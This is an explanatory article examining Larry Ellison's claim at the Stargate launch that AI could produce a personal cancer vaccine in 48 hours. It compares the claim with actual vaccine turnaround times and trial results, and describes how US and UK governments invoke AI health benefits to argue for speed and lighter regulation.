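# Larry Ellison's cancer-vaccine promise at the Stargate launch and the political use of AI cures

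## What Ellison, Altman and Trump said at the Stargate launch

On 21 January 2025 Larry Ellison, the chairman and co-founder of the software company Oracle, said at the White House that artificial intelligence could help make a vaccine against one patient's cancer "in about 48 hours". He was speaking at the launch of Stargate, a new company that planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Moments earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that AI would cure diseases at "an unprecedented rate". President Donald Trump, on his first full day back in office, hosted the event and asked the question that led to both remarks.

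Promises like this are the premise of the cure argument, which says that because AI will cure diseases, companies should develop it faster or governments should regulate them less. Supporters and critics of this argument often confuse three questions: whether personal cancer vaccines work, whether AI makes them quick to produce, and whether either fact supports a given policy.

### Stargate, AGI and mRNA vaccines

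OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) set out Stargate's plan to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The project's first shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. The money was private, although some later accounts described Stargate as a federal programme. The government's role was to make land and electricity easier to get.

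The larger aim of the data centres is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Son also spoke of artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical later stage at which AI would far surpass people.

An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making a protein. KFF Health News' *MRNA Vaccines, Once a Trump Boast, Now Face Attacks* describes how the covid shots work: the mRNA enters muscle cells, the cells make a protein found on the surface of the virus, the immune system learns to attack that protein, and the cells then break the mRNA down. Healthy people get such a vaccine to prevent infection, and everyone gets the same product. The vaccine Ellison described would go to someone who already has cancer. A tumour's mutations produce altered protein fragments, called neoantigens, that healthy tissue lacks. The mRNA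 would carry instructions for some of these so that the immune system learns to attack the cells bearing them. Each patient needs a separate product because mutations differ so much between patients' tumours. Researchers also call a personal cancer vaccine "individualized neoantigen therapy", which makes it clearer that this is a treatment.

### The event in order

The launch lasted about 46 minutes, according to the time stamps in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), and Trump spoke for more than three quarters of it. He began with the investment and the jobs, then described what his administration would do. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, because the companies would need a great deal of electricity and "we have to get this stuff built". He said they could build power plants beside their data centres if they wished. His stated reason was competition, above all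 with China. Nobody had yet mentioned medicine, so Trump did not base his promise of emergency powers on it.

Ellison spoke next, starting with the ten buildings under construction in Abilene, Texas, each half a million square feet. He then picked out electronic health records as perhaps "the most charismatic" application of the new computing power. In The Singju Post's transcript, he imagines a doctor on a remote reservation who can see how a specialist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading New York cancer hospital, would treat the same patient. This was a more modest claim than what followed, because it involved giving doctors better advice from existing knowledge rather than developing new treatments.

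Son thanked Trump and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would then solve problems people had never thought they could solve. In short opening remarks, Altman called Stargate "the most important project of this era", talked about jobs and a new industry, and said he was pleased to be building AGI in the United States. He did not bring up disease unprompted.

Trump said he had heard "so many positive things" about AI and medical research, and he asked Altman how it would help with "cancer and all the different problems". Altman first deferred to his partners, saying they could "maybe share more" about their work. He then predicted that as the technology progressed, people would be astonished by how quickly they cured one cancer after another, and heart disease too. He gave no date and did not explain how the cures would come about.

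The president thanked him. Ellison then stepped up, said "Let's dig in and answer that question" and talked for about ninety seconds. Trump's question prompted the talk of cures, but Ellison brought up the vaccine himself. The transcripts don't show whether the men had agreed on the question beforehand.

Within a minute of Ellison finishing, Trump promised to make the project "as easy as it can be" for the companies. When a reporter later asked whether he would cancel his predecessor Joe Biden's order opening federal land to data centres, Trump said he would keep it. He never said at the launch that the promised cures justified this help, but listeners who heard the two promises together could make that connection themselves.

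### Four claims and two meanings of "48 hours"

Ellison introduced the vaccine as one of the most exciting things "we're working on", using tools from OpenAI and SoftBank. His account ran through four steps, each of which could succeed or fail separately:

1. Fragments of a tumour float in the blood. AI can read a blood test and find, early, the cancers that are "actually seriously threatening the person".
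2. A laboratory then sequences the tumour's genes.
3. From the sequence it is possible to design a vaccine for that one patient.
4. Robots, again with AI, can make the mRNA vaccine in about 48 hours.

The first step contains two claims, since finding a cancer early and telling whether it is dangerous are different tasks. Ellison took for granted that the finished vaccine would work. He named no drug company, clinical trial or date, and he left out the safety checks that come between making a medicine and giving it to someone. His wording was also inconsistent about what already existed. He said the team was "currently working on" a vaccine and that AI diagnosis "has the promise" of becoming a simple blood test, but he also said "you can make" the vaccine in two days, as if someone already did. He closed with the language of a forecast, calling all of it "the promise of AI and the promise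 of the future".

Ellison mentioned 48 hours twice, with different meanings. He first said "you can make that vaccine" in about that time, which covers only manufacture, from a completed design to a finished vaccine. In his next sentence he asked his audience to imagine early detection, the development of a vaccine "for your particular cancer", and then having "that vaccine available in 48 hours". This second period ends when the patient can have the vaccine, but he did not say when it starts, and it may well include sequencing and design. It is close to the turnaround time that doctors care about, which runs from taking a tumour sample to releasing or giving the finished vaccine.

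Many people saw the second version of the claim. Business Today (2025) reported that AI could make the vaccine available for every individual in 48 hours, and KFF Health News quoted only the "available" sentence. HCN's *New Federal AI Project Could Help Create Cancer mRNA Vaccine* described the 48 hours as the time "from detection to vaccine production", though Ellison never said that the 48 hours started at detection.

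It is fairer to hold Ellison to the narrower reading, because he gave it first, tied it to a definite step, and was describing something mRNA technology makes possible. Scientific American explains that developers design the mRNA instructions on a computer and that the manufacturing process stays the same from one vaccine to the next. But a listener with cancer would have heard the broader promise, and Ellison did nothing to correct it. Some doctors objected to more than the timetable. In *Artificial intelligence and mRNA vaccines are not going to cure cancer*, Prasad argued that vaccines of this type do not work at all.

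### What the partners put in writing

The announcement that OpenAI and SoftBank published the same day does not mention health, cancer or medicine. The companies wrote that Stargate would secure American leadership in AI, create hundreds of thousands of jobs, benefit the whole world economically, help re-industrialise the United States and protect the national security of America and its allies. They also hoped that people would use AI "to elevate humanity".

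Health was therefore part of the spoken case for Stargate but not the written one. This omission doesn't prove that the partners did not believe in the health benefits, because the announcement lists OpenAI and SoftBank as its authors, and Oracle was the partner with a large health business. But it is evidence against a description that soon became common. *How Political Attacks Could Crush the mRNA Vaccine Revolution* (Dolgin, 2025), a feature in Nature, counted mRNA cancer treatment among the initiative's "most transformative goals". The partners described the goal as computing capacity for OpenAI, and a cancer vaccine was one use that a shareholder hoped he or others would make of it.

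### Oracle's interests and Ellison's earlier claims

Oracle stood to gain from Stargate both as a shareholder and as one of the firms that would build and run the system. It was already growing fast because of demand for AI. Six weeks before the launch, Oracle (2024) reported that its cloud infrastructure revenue had risen 52% in a year and that customers had signed contracts for $97 billion of future business. On the call with investors that day, transcribed in AllMind AI's *ORCL Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, Ellison named OpenAI first in his list of major AI customers.

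Oracle also had a stake in medical records, having bought Cerner, a maker of electronic record systems for hospitals, for $28 billion in 2022. A scheme that sequences every patient's tumour and matches the result to a medical history would need computing power and health databases, both of which Oracle sells. Three weeks after the launch, Ellison urged governments at the World Governments Summit in Dubai to move health records and genomic data into "a single, unified data platform", The Sociable reported. He also had business with the new administration outside medicine. Trump said during the launch that he would like Ellison to buy the video app TikTok, and Fortune's *80-year-old tech billionaire Larry Ellison makes an unexpected comeback* (2025) described Ellison as central to both TikTok's fate and AI's demand for infrastructure. Ellison therefore had considerable commercial interests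 at stake when he made the vaccine claim, though this does not make the claim false.

Ellison had been talking about AI and cancer for some years, and most parts of his White House speech had earlier versions. Preston (2022), in *Larry Ellison commits Oracle to take on healthcare's biggest challenges*, recounts that at Oracle's 2022 conference he described software that monitored cancer patients at home to keep them out of hospital. Vaccines came up only in connection with Oracle's covid work, such as screening more than 600,000 volunteers for trials. The slides for his 2023 keynote, Oracle's *Generative AI Changes Everything* (2023), advertised early cancer detection from images of biopsy samples, a different method from the blood test he later described. In October 2024, according to Ricadela (2024), in *Health data should be as global, accessible as credit cards*, he compared a remote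 western clinic with a big-city cancer centre, much as he would in front of Trump. By December he was listing "drug design" and genomic analysis for cancer diagnosis among the tasks Oracle's AI software performed.

None of these includes a personal cancer vaccine or the 48-hour figure. Detection, genomics and the remote clinic were already familiar from Oracle's sales pitches by January 2025. The vaccine was new, and Ellison had no published result from Oracle to support it.

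### First reactions

Some of the coverage was favourable. Fox Business credited the president's deal in its headline, *Trump's AI deal fueling early cancer detection*, and quoted Ellison at length. Other observers focused on the investment rather than the medicine. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who by then ran a rival company, xAI, wrote on his social network X that the partners did not have the money, which Altman denied. In an explainer published the day after the launch, Just Security questioned whether there would be enough demand for data centres on such a scale, and noted that some communities were resisting them because of the electricity and water they use.

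The angriest response to the vaccine came from Trump's own side. Western Standard's *MAGA nation pushes back on digital ID, mRNA vaccines* collected posts from his supporters, one of whom warned that he "will lose his base if he supports more mRNA vaccines". The right-wing commentator Evan Kilgore traced the hostility to Operation Warp Speed, Trump's first-term programme to speed covid vaccines into use. Trump had already faced such hostility in December 2021, when an audience booed him for saying he had taken a booster. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, called better health one of Stargate's "nice-sounding aims".

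A handful of posts cannot show how most Trump voters felt. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Claims about AI-driven mRNA vaccines stirs up controversy* found online predictions of a "mass extinction event", but also people who defended mRNA technology and others who thought Ellison had underestimated the complexity of the immune system. Still, polling suggests that the distrust extended well beyond a few accounts on X. In a survey published that same month by the health research organisation KFF, four in ten Republicans thought it probably or definitely true that covid vaccines had killed more people than the virus had, up from a quarter in 2023.

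A large part of Trump's party had reason to dislike the mRNA promise Ellison made at Trump's event, and Trump's choice for health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., shared their suspicion. Kennedy had petitioned regulators in 2021 to withdraw approval of the covid shots. He took office within weeks of the launch, and in August 2025 his department cut its funding for mRNA vaccine projects.

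## Whether AI can deliver a personal cancer vaccine in 48 hours

Published turnaround times for personal cancer vaccines range from about five weeks to several months. AI already helps companies design these vaccines and schedule their production, but much of the wait is for laboratory and factory work that better software does not remove. The vaccines have done better than sceptics such as Prasad expected. In October 2026 the drug companies Moderna and Merck reported that theirs made melanoma, a skin cancer, less likely to return after surgery.

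### From tumour sample to injection

Moderna and its German rival BioNTech follow broadly the same sequence, most of which PharmaVoice, a trade publication, and BioSpace's *Companies Confront Challenge of Making Bespoke mRNA Therapies Fast* describe:

1. Doctors take a piece of the tumour and a sample of healthy cells, usually from blood.
2. A laboratory sequences the genes of both and compares them to find the tumour's mutations.
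3. Software ranks the mutations, and the company chooses which neoantigens to target. Moderna's vaccine can hold 34 and BioNTech's 20.
4. A factory makes mRNA that encodes the chosen neoantigens.
5. The factory packs the mRNA into tiny fat particles, which protect it and help it enter cells.
6. Staff purify the batch and test it, including for sterility, before they release it.
7. A courier takes it to the clinic, with records that tie it to the right patient.

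AI matters most in ranking the mutations a vaccine could target. A tumour can have far more mutations than a vaccine can include, and many would make poor targets. Cells display fragments of their proteins on surface molecules called HLA, which vary from person to person. A mutation is a useful target only if its fragment binds to the patient's HLA molecules and the immune system's T cells then recognise it. Demircan, Yıldırım and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized mRNA Neoantigen Vaccines in Cancer*, explain that developers increasingly predict which mutations will meet these conditions by using machine-learning models trained on fragments that laboratories have found on real cells.

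The models predict binding well. *Artificial intelligence for translational personalized neoantigen cancer vaccine development* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which one model scored 0.91 at telling fragments that bind from those that do not, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predicting what T cells will recognise is much harder. When BioNTech and its partner Genentech tested a vaccine in pancreatic cancer, only 25 of the 230 neoantigens given to patients produced a measurable T-cell response. *Individualized mRNA vaccines evoke durable T cell immunity in adjuvant TNBC* (Sahin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in BioNTech's breast-cancer trial, direct blood tests found responses to 43 of 251 mutations. A more sensitive test, on eight of the 14 patients, found responses to about half.

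Better ranking could therefore make the vaccines more effective, and this may be AI's most valuable contribution. But according to Wei and colleagues, there is still little direct evidence that neoantigens chosen by AI produce better results in patients than those chosen by experts or older rules.

AI can also shorten the analysis. Lennard Lee, an Oxford cancer doctor who leads a British project on AI-designed vaccines, said in The Queen's College, Oxford's *Can AI accelerate a cancer vaccine* that analyses which once took six months now take around 72 hours. That is a large gain for a research group, but the analysis alone still takes longer than the 48 hours Ellison's listeners expected for the whole vaccine. A company would also save far less than six months, because Moderna completes the entire process in about six weeks.

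AI helps plan production in the factory. Each patient needs a separate batch, so a company that treats thousands of people must run thousands of small batches side by side. Moderna told BioSpace that an AI tool automatically schedules each batch according to what the plant can handle at that moment. This can reduce the time a patient's sample waits in a queue. Researchers also use AI to search for better fat particles, but they do this while developing a vaccine, so it does not shorten the wait for each patient.

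Wei and colleagues report that in one early melanoma trial, 103 days passed between selecting the mutations and releasing the vaccine. Sequencing and ranking were finished before those 103 days began, so faster ranking software could not have shortened them. Factories have improved since then, and Ellison was right that automation would matter. But PharmaVoice still puts Moderna's typical manufacturing time at "a few weeks", even though the company has automated the process. So 48 hours is still far off, even if Ellison's claim covers only manufacturing.

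### The blood test

Ellison's plan started with a blood test, read by AI, that would find dangerous cancers early. The vaccine programmes described here start from tumour tissue, so their results do not show whether such a test works.

Prasad explained why a positive test would not be enough. Doctors would still have to find the tumour on a scan to remove it, and the test would only frighten a patient whose tumour they could not find. Some growths look like cancer under a microscope but would never kill anyone, while others have already spread by the time a surgeon removes them. He also doubted that anyone had the properly labelled data to train an AI to tell these cases apart. Because a test can find many more cancers without saving anyone, a useful trial would have to show that people who take the test live longer.

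### Turnaround times compared

Companies and researchers measure turnaround time from different starting points, so the figures below do not rank the manufacturers by speed.

| Vaccine | Start | End | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison's claim, narrow reading | Completed design | Finished vaccine | 48 hours | White House launch |
| Moderna and Merck | Sample collection | Injection | About 6 weeks | BioSpace |
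| BioNTech, breast cancer | Arrival of sample | Release of vaccine | Average 69 days (34 to 125) | Sahin and colleagues |
| BioNTech and Genentech, pancreatic cancer | Surgery | First dose | Median 9.4 weeks (7.4 to 11.0) | Wei and colleagues |
| Early RNA vaccine, melanoma | Selection of mutations | Release of vaccine | 103 days (89 to 160) | Wei and colleagues |

BioNTech might be faster today than the breast-cancer figure suggests. Sahin and colleagues wrote that they wanted to establish a reliable process from surgery to vaccination and were not trying to minimise the time. Their fastest vaccine still took 34 days, 17 times as long as Ellison's 48 hours.

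In 2019 Moderna said that its usual turnaround was 50 to 60 days, and it has since cut that by one to three weeks. It already meets the industry's target. Amy Walker, who runs a company that supplies DNA to mRNA manufacturers, told PharmaVoice that the shared aim was six to eight weeks from biopsy to dose.

### The melanoma trial of October 2026

The best evidence that these vaccines work comes from INTerpath-001, a phase 3 trial, the large-scale stage that companies usually complete before seeking approval. It tested intismeran autogene, which Moderna makes with Merck. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, reports the full results. The trial enrolled 1,137 patients whose melanoma had been completely removed by surgery but was at risk of returning. Researchers randomly assigned them to the vaccine or a placebo in a 2:1 ratio. Everyone also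 received Keytruda, a Merck drug that stops tumours from switching off T cells and that doctors already use after such surgery.

After a median follow-up of about two years, the rate of recurrence or death was 42% lower in the vaccine group (hazard ratio 0.58, plausible range 0.45 to 0.75). At two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of those on Keytruda alone. On these figures, doctors would have to vaccinate about eight patients for one more to reach two years without a recurrence. The vaccine also lowered the rate of distant spread or death by 38%. About half the vaccinated patients had a fever, but severe side effects were nearly as common on Keytruda alone.

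The vaccine made no difference in the first six months, when the hazard ratio was 0.99. After that, the rate of recurrence or death was 58% lower in the vaccine group. That figure covers only patients who had gone six months without a relapse, so it is less reliable than the result for the whole trial. But a delay makes sense for a treatment that builds up T cells over repeated doses.

The companies reported a favourable trend in overall survival, but it is too early to say whether the vaccine helps people live longer. Some analysts questioned how much the vaccine adds to existing options. The bank RBC Capital Markets thought immunotherapy before surgery might work about as well and cost less.

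The vaccine is still experimental. The companies said in October that they were talking to regulators. MarketWatch published *Moderna's cancer vaccine is 'likely' to get approved* (2026) two days after the results. No regulatory decision had been reported by early December 2026.

Success in melanoma may not carry over to other cancers, because melanomas tend to have many mutations and respond well to immunotherapy. Colorectal cancer is usually harder to treat with immunotherapy, and BioNTech and Genentech stopped a vaccine trial in it nine days after Moderna and Merck first announced in August that their melanoma trial had succeeded. Independent monitors had concluded that continuing was unlikely to change the result. The colorectal trial also tested the vaccine without a drug like Keytruda, so the cancer type may not be the only reason it failed. Merck's *Exploring an individualized approach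 to cancer care* (2026) lists trials of intismeran in lung, bladder and kidney cancer, with estimated completion dates between 2027 and 2034.

### What a two-day vaccine would change

In the melanoma trial, patients received up to nine doses, three weeks apart, so the ninth dose came 24 weeks after the first. If production took six weeks, the whole course, from tumour sample to last dose, would take 30 weeks, or 210 days. If production took two days, the course would take 170 days, which is 19% shorter.

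Faster production is worth having, but it saves little time compared with how long it takes to find out whether the vaccine works. The median follow-up in INTerpath-001 was 24.6 months, and recruiting the patients took further time. Two-day production would have brought the result forward by weeks at most, because the researchers still had to wait to see whose cancer came back, which no computer could have told them in advance.

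Speed matters more to people whose cancer has already spread. Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, told investors that such patients "tend to progress quite quickly", and that before testing the vaccine in them, the company made sure it could deliver it within six weeks. Wei and colleagues add that a tumour can change while the vaccine is being made, making the chosen neoantigens less relevant. A vaccine that arrived within days could reach these patients before they became too ill to benefit.

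The delay also continues after vaccination, because an effective immune response takes six to eight weeks to develop, according to BioNTech's chief medical officer, Özlem Türeci. She said this might explain why an earlier trial of the company's vaccine failed, and that BioNTech would concentrate on patients who have had surgery and have little cancer left. Patients can also be treated while they wait for their personal vaccine. In BioNTech's breast-cancer trial, the first three patients received a ready-made mRNA vaccine against more common tumour proteins until their personal one was ready.

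### Prasad, Ricks and how much credit AI deserves

Prasad was sceptical in January 2025 because researchers had studied hundreds of therapeutic cancer vaccines over 50 years and, he wrote, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, had approved only one. He also distrusted that one, a prostate cancer vaccine called Provenge, because he suspected that its trial had made it look good by delaying useful treatment for the comparison group. He thought that vaccines probably could not stimulate cancer patients' immune systems in this way, and that mRNA would not change that. He also dismissed Moderna's earlier melanoma trial as too small and "so unreliable", because researchers had lost track of too many patients.

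The larger trial contradicts his flat statement that such vaccines "do not work", at least for melanoma patients who have had surgery and also take Keytruda. After so many failures, though, it was reasonable to expect another and to want a larger trial. The smaller study's results have also held up. Clinical Research News' *Moderna and Merck Report Five-Year Melanoma Data Showing Durable Benefit* (2026) gives a 49% reduction in recurrence or death after five years, which is somewhat larger than the phase 3 effect but consistent with it. His doubts still have support in other settings, since BioNTech's vaccine failed in colorectal cancer and, in the earlier trial that Türeci discussed, against advanced disease.

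Prasad's opinion mattered more from May 2025, when he took charge of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines. The agency later refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine, but had reversed that decision by June 2026. Kansteiner (2026), in *Amenable FDA review bodes well for Moderna's mRNA flu shot*, judged the FDA's assessment encouraging for the company. A flu vaccine for healthy people raises different questions from a cancer treatment, so this episode is a poor guide to how the FDA will treat intismeran.

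David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, doubts the AI more than the vaccines. In a March 2026 interview reported in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026), he said that general AI models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because developers had trained them on human language. He considered predicting a protein's structure, which AI does well, to be perhaps one of a thousand kinds of problem in drug discovery. General models have improved quickly since then. His company uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, and he expects progress to come from many narrow models trained on specialist data. The software that ranks neoantigens is of this narrow kind, so its usefulness is consistent with his view.

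It is therefore a mistake to credit the melanoma result mainly to AI. Software helped choose each patient's neoantigens and organise the batches, and without it Moderna could hardly have made so many different vaccines. But the trial compared the vaccine with a placebo, not AI-chosen neoantigens with neoantigens chosen another way, so it cannot show how much AI contributed. When Moderna's chief executive, Bancel (2026), celebrated the news in *IR Insights* in August, he credited mRNA technology and more than ten years of work, and did not mention AI.

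### What became of Ellison's project

Ellison said in January 2025 that "we're working on" the vaccine. The closest project since then involves the Ellison Institute of Technology, which he founded in Oxford, but the institute does not appear to run its own cancer-vaccine programme. The site menu on the institute's *New EIT team to pioneer plant science innovation*, from late November 2026, lists work on subjects including plants, pathogens, robotics and batteries, but not cancer vaccines. The institute's largest known commitment to vaccines is £118 million, announced in the University of Oxford's *Oxford launches major new AI vaccine research programme* (2025), to study how the body fights infection, using AI and studies that deliberately expose volunteers to a disease.

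Lee, who leads the cancer work, is chief medical officer of the institute's clinic and an Oxford researcher. Several of his collaborators also work for Ellison, but much of the support comes from the British state. The Ellison Institute of Technology's *EIT's Dr Lennard Lee Secures UK AI Supercomputing Award* describes a government grant of 10,000 hours of processor time on Dawn, a public supercomputer in Cambridge. A thousand of its chips would use that up in ten hours, so the early research needed far less computing power than a Stargate data centre provides, though later models may need more. Lee has also received money from the Medical Research Council, a public funder. *What if Every Patient's Immune System Could be Guided*, an article about the project that Lee wrote with Bryan, Conway and colleagues, does not mention Oracle.

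Bryan and colleagues are more careful in the article than Ellison was. They want to train one model on genes, proteins, tissue images and immune responses, because about four in five of the targets that existing tools choose produce no measurable response. They say that computation alone will not solve the problem.

Lee's team has since moved the project into the laboratory, where an AI agent it built, called CIARA, has supervised access to robotic equipment to help test whether predicted targets provoke an immune response. Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026) reports that early tests found measurable responses to targets chosen by AI, and that in October the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave the project a further £8 million. The team now plans to build automated systems that make mRNA vaccines close to the patient, much as Ellison described. In August 2026, 19 months after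 the launch, Lee still hoped to see the first British cancer vaccine designed by AI within a year. A small trial would then test whether such vaccines are safe and practical to make, and whether they provoke the intended immune response.

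## How the US and UK governments use health benefits to argue for speed and lighter rules

Politicians mention the health benefits of AI simply to praise the technology, to justify a health programme such as research into childhood cancer, or to argue for faster development or lighter regulation of AI in general. The same claim about cures can serve any of these purposes, so it helps to ask which decision it is being used to support.

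In its official documents, the Trump administration argues for speed mostly on the grounds of competition with China, jobs and national security. It mentions cures less than the Stargate launch might suggest. British ministers rely more on health benefits, probably because they run the National Health Service (NHS) and voters judge them by it.

### Vance's speech and the AI Action Plan

Three weeks after the Stargate launch, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He predicted "revolutionary applications" in economic innovation, job creation, national security, healthcare and free expression, and warned that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

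This is a weak version of the cure argument, because healthcare is one of five benefits that Vance weighs together against regulation, and his conclusion would be the same without it. None of his four main points was about health. He wanted American AI to lead the world, governments to avoid excessive regulation, AI to stay free of ideological bias, and workers to benefit. He later said that AI would make healthcare providers "better at treating diseases", but he was explaining that the industry also depends on people who work with their hands. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised him for rejecting "risk-averse" European regulation.

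That July, the White House set out its policy in detail in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The introduction predicts that AI will help Americans "manufacture new drugs" and develop new materials and chemicals, and that breakthroughs in medicine and other fields will raise living standards. These passages praise AI but don't tie any particular policy to health.

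Health matters more in the plan's section on why organisations are slow to use AI. The White House named healthcare as a sector that is "especially slow to adopt" it, and blamed distrust, a "complex regulatory landscape" and a lack of clear standards. It proposed regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed or specially adapted rules, to be created with help from the FDA and the financial regulator, among others. This is a modest example of the cure argument, because slow adoption in healthcare helps to justify sandboxes that other industries could use too. But the White House was criticising the slow uptake of existing tools, and did not claim that regulation was holding back a cure. It also called for national standards for AI in healthcare, so it wanted clearer rules as well as looser ones.

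MedCity News (2025) reported that leaders in healthcare AI welcomed the plan overall but noticed that it left out AI safety, patient consent and the role of important health regulators. These gaps matter if distrust is one reason hospitals hesitate.

The plan doesn't use health to justify its proposals on construction and state laws, although Ellison had talked about cancer at an event to promote data centres. To get data centres built quickly, the administration wanted to spare many of them a full environmental review and open federal land to them. It argued that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China "rapidly built out their grid". It also wanted federal agencies to limit AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws, arguing that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy".

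The plan mentions cures only once, in a biosecurity passage that calls for a stricter rule. The White House predicted "cures for new diseases" but warned that the same abilities could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It therefore proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check who their customers are. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises.

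### Childhood cancer and the Genesis Mission

On 30 September 2025 Trump signed an order on AI and childhood cancer, *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Health is the purpose of this policy. The order builds on the Childhood Cancer Data Initiative, which Trump's first administration set up in 2019 with $50 million a year for ten years. It directs officials to combine data from different sources, use AI to predict how patients will respond to treatment, and improve clinical trial design and participant selection. The stated reason for using AI is the chance to reduce childhood cancer "more quickly".

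Officials had to carry out the order "in alignment with" the AI Action Plan, a requirement that links it to the administration's wider agenda. But the order does not relax any rule for AI companies, and it says that patients and parents should keep control of their health information. It also sets no new budget; the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prioritizes Harnessing American AI Innovation* (2025), says the extra investment should come from "existing Federal funds".

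When Trump signed the order, his spoken promise went well beyond the written policy, as had happened at the Stargate launch. In the American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer* (2025), he tells the young patients present, "You're all going to be better very soon." Nothing in the order could justify that. Better data and trials may help future patients, but only after years.

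The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched that November, is a broader programme to use AI in science. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in one platform. Trump justified the programme by citing "a race for global technology dominance" and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Biotechnology is one of six priority fields, but the order does not mention disease, medicine or cures.

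The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), a fact sheet for the public, adds "health security" to the mission's goals. As one piece of evidence that science has stalled, it says that "new drug approvals have declined" since the 1990s. That is misleading, because the FDA's drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about twice as many as in a typical year of the 2000s. Productivity is a real problem, though, because research spending has grown much faster than approvals.

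Genesis is a research programme, and health is a minor part of the case for it. Scientific American noted that the order set no budget and came after massive cuts to federal research grants. Those cuts would be hard to explain if cures were the government's top priority, since the AI Action Plan had warned that AI predictions are "of little use" unless scientists can also run more experiments.

### State AI laws and the statements of 2026

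Trump made his strongest attack on AI regulation in December 2025 without mentioning health. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they judged too onerous. His main reason was that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win a "race with adversaries for supremacy". He added that 50 sets of rules would burden start-ups, that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, and that some laws reached beyond state borders.

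An executive order cannot by itself cancel state laws, so in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override many of them. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also asked for faster permits, regulatory sandboxes and no new federal AI regulator. It discussed children's safety, electricity bills, copyright, free speech and jobs, but again not medicine. The AI Action Plan had linked the sandboxes to healthcare, but the framework dropped that link and justified them by American ingenuity and leadership.

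Later in 2026 the administration began to ask for some checks on AI. In June, Newsday reported, Trump signed an order under which companies could choose to let the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared the policy would weaken America's technological lead. The White House said in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the aim was to ensure that "the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly" against threats.

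On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that it includes internal and external reviews. Trump also signed an order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

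The accord was a response to fears about AI, and its terms concern safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump refused to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Trump and several company heads met reporters that day, and Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026) records that the first question was who should be accountable if an AI agent committed a crime such as hacking. At the Stargate launch 20 months earlier, Trump had steered the conversation towards cancer.

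### The cut to mRNA vaccine research

In August 2025, between the AI Action Plan and the childhood cancer order, the health department began closing down much of its work on mRNA, the technology behind Ellison's promised vaccine. On 5 August it announced the end of 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which prepares for pandemics and biological attacks. In May the department had also cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird-flu vaccine.

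The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to vaccines that were safer and would keep working as viruses mutated. Protection against covid infection does fade within months, but Kennedy's statement left out that the covid vaccines protected people much better against severe illness and death, which is the main reason to give them.

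The cut ended projects on infectious diseases and did not cover cancer. The department said in its release that its other uses of mRNA were unaffected. A week later, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote in The Washington Post that the department would continue to support mRNA research in cancer. Bhattacharya's reason for the cut, that mRNA vaccines had lost the public's trust, differed from Kennedy's. The cut also did not stop Moderna and Merck's melanoma trial, because the companies paid for it themselves.

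Critics thought the damage would spread anyway. Bill Cassidy, a doctor and Republican senator who then chaired the Senate health committee, said Kennedy had ceded to China a technology needed against both cancer and infectious disease. Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease expert at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he had not seen a more dangerous public health decision in 50 years. He was worried about pandemics, when the speed of mRNA production matters most.

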